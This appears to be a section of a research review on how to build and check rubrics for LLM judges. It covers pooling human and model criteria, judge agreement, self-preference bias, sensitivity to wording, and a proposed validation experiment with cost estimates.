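The experiment does not support the paper's claim that the merged rubric "explicitly eliminates single-source bias". The researchers did not measure bias, and a higher score after training could have other causes. Pooling alone could raise the score, since Tkachenko and colleagues found that even drafts from a single model work better when pooled. The experiment did not test for this by comparing lists from several models with several lists from one model. A single model also carries out each merge, so its preferences can affect the result.

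Even if pooling worked as intended, it would usually only dilute such a bias. It would eliminate the bias only if the merging model deleted the biased criterion as unnecessary.

A better test would use GPT-5.1's rubrics, Gemini's rubrics and the pooled ones to score answers from both model families, then compare the scores with ratings from people who don't know which model wrote each answer. If GPT-5.1's rubrics overrated GPT answers by 4 points relative to the human ratings, and the pooled rubrics overrated them by 2, pooling would have halved the bias. The same method could check for bias toward long answers or lists.

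The harder criteria come closer to what people usually mean by finer distinctions. In the paper's example, the criterion changes from whether code is correct to whether it handles a special case in time proportional to the size of the input. The new criterion can separate two correct programs, but the distinction may not be useful, because someone with a list of ten items won't notice the difference in speed.

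The paper also reports that a large model, Qwen3-235B, averages only about 0.6 on these rubrics, and that larger and smaller models get clearly different scores. The low average leaves room for better answers to score higher, but irrelevant criteria would also lower it. A rubric that separates a large model from a small one may still fail to distinguish between two good answers written by similar models.

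### More criteria or finer ones

A long rubric can hide a difference that a short one would show. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the better of two replies meets two more of them than the worse one does. If the judge gets each verdict wrong 5% of the time, independently, the better reply comes out ahead about 95% of the time, counting ties as half. Adding 30 criteria that both replies meet would not affect the order if the judge were perfect, but this judge would have 30 more chances to make a mistake on each reply, and the better reply would come out ahead only about 82% of the time. If the better reply instead met eight more of the 40 criteria than the worse one, it would almost always come out ahead.

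*RubricRAG* tested how specific criteria need to be. Judges from the Qwen family scored a good and a bad answer to each HealthBench question in four ways:

- with no rubric;
- with five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness;
- with 37 more detailed criteria shared by many questions;
- with the physicians' criteria for that particular question.

The judges chose the good answer most often with the question-specific criteria. With the more general rubrics, they often marked both answers as meeting the same criteria, which produced many ties. HealthBench questions have only about ten specific criteria each on average, so specific content apparently helped more than a longer list.

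The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the bad answers were artificial. A model wrote them by answering each question while trying to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions. Such answers are likely to miss requirements specific to the question, so they are easy to catch with a question-specific rubric. Real answers usually differ in less obvious ways.

The same paper tested whether human rubrics for other questions can help a model write better ones. Qwen3 14B wrote rubrics for 300 HealthBench questions, and a judge used them to score one physician-written answer to each. When the model saw no examples, these scores correlated at 0.43 with scores from the physicians' rubrics. The correlation rose to 0.47 when the model saw 20 random human rubrics, and to 0.55 when it saw rubrics for 20 similar questions. With similar examples, the share of physicians' criteria that the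 model missed fell from 56% to 41%, but the share of near-duplicate pairs rose from 13% to 17%.

These correlations compare scores across different questions, so they don't show whether the rubrics can rank several answers to one question. On that measure, Tkachenko and colleagues saw no benefit from giving GPT-5.1 expert rubrics for other tasks as examples. They suggest that tasks in the same dataset may need very different rubrics, and that their detailed instructions may have left little for the examples to add. They don't describe choosing the examples for similarity, and doing so made a clear difference for Qwen.

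Some of the improvement in *RubricRAG* may come from fixing a basic mistake. One user was in labour at a small rural health post and asked what to do about complications. Without examples, the model wrote ten criteria, all describing good behaviour, but gave five of them negative weights. An answer would lose 5 points, for example, if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The positive weights add up to 17 and the negative weights to −17, so a reply that met all ten criteria would score zero. With similar rubrics as examples, the model made this mistake in one of twelve criteria. Mistakes like this probably help explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under rubrics written without examples, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics.

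Other model-written rubrics are too generous, as the 17.9-point rise in average scores in *PanCanBench* showed. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, found the same tendency in rubrics for judging whether an AI agent has reproduced a research paper's experiments. They tested two models with four ways of generating rubrics and compared the resulting scores with those from reference rubrics. The best setting came close to the human baseline, but the model-written rubrics were often too detailed, gave overly high scores, and adapted poorly to different research fields.

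Too much detail can make a rubric lenient. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to three criteria: the agent sets up the software, runs the right method and obtains the paper's main result. An attempt that meets all but the last scores 2/3, or 0.67. If a model splits the setup criterion into eight small checks, each weighted the same as the other two criteria, the same attempt scores 9/10, or 0.90. A complete reproduction scores 1 under both rubrics, so the added detail shrinks the difference between success and failure from 0.33 to 0.10.

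Useful detail narrows what counts as a correct answer. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which generates rubrics for financial research with expert guidance, found that other methods named most of the experts' criteria but left out the required values. If a criterion requires only that an answer give a company's revenue growth, an answer with the wrong figure can pass. Adding the correct figure makes the criterion stricter without lengthening the rubric. Pooling is likely to help here when one contributor knows the figure and the editor keeps the more specific version.

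Models also have trouble judging which details matter if they don't know the purpose of a question. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) studies the automatic marking of short answers and finds that replacing human-written rubrics with model-written ones does not consistently preserve performance. The models had only the public data, not the teachers' intentions or marking conventions. A teacher could supply these, for example by explaining what separates a one-mark answer from a two-mark answer.

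But a contributor's knowledge can also make a criterion too narrow. In another experiment, Tkachenko and colleagues had a model compare answers with one written by an expert and turn the flaws it found into criteria. Some of these criteria required the expert's particular choices and so risked penalising other correct answers. A second expert who would have solved the task differently could spot them, if the editor asks both experts which criteria are necessary instead of just combining their lists.

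## Whether pooled rubrics give more reliable scores

Pooling contributors makes scores depend less on who wrote the rubric. It does not directly make judges agree, because a judge who misreads a criterion such as "warns that the result is not an all-clear" will misread it however many people proposed it.

Suppose the scores from any two contributors' rubrics have a correlation of r. If two separate panels of n contributors each pool their criteria, the expected correlation between the two sets of pooled scores is

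nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which test designers use to work out how much more consistent a longer exam would be. If r is 0.5, the correlation is 0.67 for panels of two and 0.80 for panels of four. The formula treats contributors as interchangeable and does not depend on whether they are right. For example, two panels of models that all overvalue headings would still agree closely.

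No published experiment seems to have tested whether judges also agree more on pooled criteria than on a single author's. The kappas of about 0.52 in *PanCanBench* come from pooled human criteria, but there is no single-author rubric to compare them with. In the experiment by Siro and colleagues, the judges' agreement depended more on the kind of text than on who wrote the criteria.

### Two clinicians and a model on the same cases

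*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* shows how much a rubric's author can matter when the judge stays the same. The study tests Hyperscribe, software that turns recordings of appointments into medical notes, and covers 823 encounters between patients and clinicians, 736 of them real.

For each case, two clinicians from a group of 20 each wrote a rubric. Each clinician first picked the best and worst of three to five notes, then wrote criteria to explain the choice. A model scored both notes three times with the new rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. OpenAI's o3 wrote a third rubric for each case, which did not have to pass this check.

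The judge was very consistent with itself. When it scored the same note twice, the median difference was 0 points out of 100 with the clinicians' rubrics and 0.75 with o3's. But these figures come from a single judge, so they don't measure whether different judges would agree.

Changing the rubric's author had a much larger effect. Two clinicians' rubrics agreed only moderately on how to rank the notes, with a median Kendall's tau below 0.6 for all seven versions of the software. A developer who used one clinician's rubric would therefore get stable scores, but could get a quite different ranking with another clinician's rubric. Even this agreement may be inflated, because the clinicians could start from a pre-filled rubric and every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the patient's chart.

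On the last three versions, where o3's rubrics caught up with the clinicians', a note's rank out of ten differed by about 1.8 places on average between a clinician and o3 and by 2.0 between two clinicians. The researchers attribute this partly to better model-written rubrics. However, their cost figures include only one o3 rubric per case, so they apparently used the same rubrics for all seven versions, in which case the change came from the notes.

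The difference in cost is easier to interpret. Clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, from which the researchers chose two per case. At $100 an hour, each accepted rubric cost about $29.50. o3's 823 rubrics cost about $14 in total, or $0.02 each.

In their plan to use both kinds of rubric, the researchers treat the share written by clinicians as a "governance parameter". A larger share ties the evaluation more closely to expert judgement but costs more. At these prices, two clinician rubrics for every case would cost about $48,600, and two for a tenth of the cases about $4,900. The developer could use o3's rubrics for every case and check them against the clinicians' on that tenth.

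The study doesn't establish what the share should be. The researchers also didn't combine the criteria into one rubric, so their results support using model-written rubrics alongside human ones but don't show how well a mixed rubric would work. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the clinicians' work and employs or contracts four of the paper's authors.

### Agreement after editing

Some evidence on rubrics written by both models and people comes from a framework by Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) for evaluating proposed changes to computer programs. As described in a survey by Chen and colleagues, a model drafts a rubric, experts refine it once, and model judges then apply it at scale. Chen and colleagues report that sharing these rubrics significantly improved agreement between human raters, but they give no figure.

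This is a good reason to give raters a shared rubric, but it does not show that the model's criteria helped. Raters without a common list may look for different things, and a list written entirely by experts might have increased their agreement just as much.

In *DETECT* (2025), a model instead revised human-written criteria for judging simplified German texts. Reviewers using the revised criteria reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, compared with 0.32 in an earlier study that used the original criteria. The datasets differed in size, so the comparison is only suggestive. Reviewers still had trouble deciding which information was essential to keep in a simplified text.

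Judges can agree more without giving better scores. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google apply rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations and casual dialogue. They split the rubrics into smaller criteria and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote these criteria using the disputed answers and the judges' explanations, but no human ratings. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria with the same instructions.

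Agreement between judges in the table is measured with Krippendorff's alpha. The measure of agreement with people differs between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| | Original rubric | Disputed criteria rewritten | Other criteria rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries: between judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| News summaries: with people | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
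| Medical conversations: between judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| Medical conversations: with people | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Casual dialogue: between judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| Casual dialogue: with people | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria for news summaries clearly raised agreement between the judges but not their agreement with experts. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher when the model had rewritten the other criteria, although these differences could be due to chance.

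The likely reason is that the editing model could not know which meaning of an ambiguous criterion the human raters had in mind, so its edits could lead all the judges to adopt the same wrong one. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then settling their meaning with human ratings or the original instructions. In a pooled rubric, the editor can also use the provenance tag to see whom to ask.

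One of their preliminary checks shows that two judges can agree and both be wrong. A criterion required the reply not to ask follow-up questions, and the test reply consisted only of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the reply broke the rule, then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also recorded it as met.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge can also be biased towards answers from particular models, whatever the rubric contains. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models answer the same questions and judge all the answers. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" in the instruction-following benchmark IFEval or passing a particular software test in LiveCodeBench. This let them identify wrong verdicts without relying on anyone's opinion.

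Their main measure is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes criteria that its own answers fail, divided by the same rate for unrelated models' answers. If those rates are 15% and 10%, the ratio is 1.5. A judge with no self-preference would have a ratio of 1.

The table shows the ratio for five judges on their own, then for a majority vote of all five on the same model's answers.

| Model | IFEval: alone | IFEval: majority | LiveCodeBench: alone | LiveCodeBench: majority |
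|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, yet its ratio was 20. It rarely passed other models' faulty code, so even a modest number of mistakes about its own code produces a large ratio. A strong model's errors may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, so difficulty explains only part of the high ratio.

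The majority vote significantly reduced self-preference for four of the five models on LiveCodeBench, but none of the changes on IFEval were significant. A majority vote can't correct mistakes that the judges share. On criteria that every model's answer had failed, the correct verdict was always "not met", but the judges agreed more than chance would predict (an alpha of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench) because they wrongly passed some of the same criteria.

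HealthBench is closer to a well-made human rubric because physicians wrote its criteria. Pombal and colleagues tested judges on it, using a majority vote of five judges as the reference and adjusting for each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by 10.9. Some models slightly underrated themselves. The reference is imperfect, but a gap of 4.6 points could easily change how two leading models rank.

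Changing who writes the criteria would not remove self-preference bias. It could make the bias worse, because self-preference was stronger for penalties and for criteria about communication or emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. Lay users often care about communication, so adding their criteria could give a biased judge more opportunities to favour its own answers. Their criteria may still be worth including, but the judges should come from model families that did not write any of the answers.

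### Verdicts that the wording predicts

A criterion's wording can also help predict the verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small language model to predict whether a judge would mark a criterion as met, using only the criterion's text and not the question or answer. On HealthBench, its balanced accuracy, which weights "met" and "not met" equally, was 80 to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

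This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. In the biopsy example, most replies advise seeing a doctor but few ask which organ the sample came from, so a program could predict many correct verdicts from the criteria alone.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of pairs, did the reverse in 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest.

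They also reversed the meaning of criteria while keeping the answers fixed. The judge changed its verdict as expected in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. These low rates probably exaggerate how often the judge was wrong, because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, an answer that never mentions a repeat biopsy fails both "says that a repeat biopsy may be needed" and "says that no repeat biopsy is needed". Most of the unchanged verdicts were failures under both versions.

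The judge was a small model from 2024, and newer ones probably do much better. But the experiment points to a risk for mixed rubrics. Criteria that the judge marked as not met tended to be longer and contain more words such as "fail" and "not". If experts write long, cautious criteria and models write short, positive ones, the judge may treat the two groups differently for reasons unrelated to the answers. Rewriting all criteria in the same style before scoring would reduce this risk, as long as a person checks that their meaning has not changed.

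### The case for a simple procedure

All these problems might seem to call for a more elaborate grading system. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested that idea with five methods:

- **Single rubric:** a model reads the whole rubric and gives a score in one step.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
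- **List of items:** the judge checks each item separately, and a program adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy adjusts the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The table shows results with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each figure is the average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scoring scale, so lower is better.

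| Method | School essays | Harmful requests | Biology questions | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | not tested | not tested |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on every task, though some of the differences on the essays and biology questions were too small to matter. The main exception was that weaker judges did better on biology questions, which had up to 22 items each, when they checked items separately. This reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.175 to 0.148.

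The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the single-rubric method with weaker baseline models that also used a single rubric, so it does not measure the benefit of simplicity. The table's comparison between methods is the relevant one for that.

"Single rubric" here means one set of instructions, which could have any number of authors. Dev and colleagues' results are evidence against assuming that a model improves a good rubric by rewriting or subdividing it, but not against pooling, because they did not vary who proposed the criteria. The evidence is limited because the experts had produced their reference scores with the original rubrics, which gives the unchanged wording an advantage, and because all five judges are now old models.

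*CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of answers to clinical questions, supports the same caution. More detailed instructions did not consistently bring a model judge's ratings closer to those of experts. They helped with correctness on a three-point scale, but general instructions worked better for relevance. A developer with a pooled rubric should therefore start by giving a strong judge all the criteria in one request, and add steps only if they improve results on answers that people have already rated.

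### A test for developers

A developer can run a fairly small experiment to find out whether mixing human and model criteria helps on their own task. Suppose they choose 20 typical questions and collect 40 answers to each from several models. Four people and four models independently write criteria for every question. An editor then prepares three rubrics per question: one from the four people's criteria, one from the four models' criteria, and one from the criteria of two people and two models.

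The editor should merge all three in the same way and cut each to 12 criteria without knowing who proposed each criterion. Otherwise, a longer mixed rubric might do better just because it averages out more judging errors. New panels of people and models should repeat the whole process for a few questions, to show how much the results change when only the panel members change.

Three judges, from model families that wrote none of the answers, then mark each criterion as met or not met. Yes-or-no verdicts are simpler to compare. In *ResearchRubrics*, agreement between people and model judges, measured by macro F1 (an accuracy score that weights each verdict equally), was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Most of that difference could come from having fewer options, because random guessing between equally common verdicts would give about 0.50 with two options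 and 0.33 with three.

The developer should calculate kappa for each criterion and each pair of judges, because an average can hide a few criteria that nobody can apply. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, similarly shows, for each of 103 criteria, how agreement changes when a model replaces one human rater. The study searches for the best combination of model and prompt, which makes its results look better than they would with a combination chosen beforehand. The developer should therefore fix the judges and instructions in advance.

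Kappa can be low even when judges agree on most answers, if nearly every answer meets the criterion. If two judges each pass 38 of 40 answers and agree on 38 verdicts, kappa is only 0.47. The developer should therefore also record the raw agreement and the share of answers that pass. With 40 answers, even a kappa of 0.7 could be off by about 0.2, so a low value is a reason to reread the criterion before deciding whether to delete it.

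Comparing kappa within topics also helps. If the human rubric contains mostly medical facts and the mixed rubric also covers tone, the human rubric may have a higher average kappa simply because facts are easier to check.

The outside measure of quality must come from people who did not write any of the criteria. For the biopsy question, other pathologists could read pairs of replies without seeing a rubric and choose the medically better one, while patients answer questions about what they understood. The developer can then count how often the better reply scores higher under each rubric.

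With 20 pairs for each of the 20 questions, there are 400 pairs. If two rubrics disagree on a fifth of them, the difference in their accuracy has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The true margin is larger because pairs from the same question are related, so a test with only 20 questions can't detect a small improvement. The developer should decide beforehand how large an improvement would justify the extra work. Han and Kim, for example, counted an increase in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05.

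Most of the cost is human time. Scoring 800 answers with three 12-item rubrics and three judges takes 86,400 verdicts. Han and Kim paid about $237 for 129,770 requests, which suggests these verdicts would cost roughly $160. If each person took as long as the clinicians did, the 80 human lists would take about 24 hours to write, plus time for editing and comparing the answers.

If judges agree more when they use the mixed rubric, but it is no better at picking the replies that experts and patients prefer, the added criteria are probably just easier to check. If it is better at picking those replies but the judges agree less, the added criteria may be valuable but unclear, and their writers should reword them. If the mixed rubric beats the models' list but not the people's, the improvement probably came from the people's criteria, and the developer can leave out the models' criteria.
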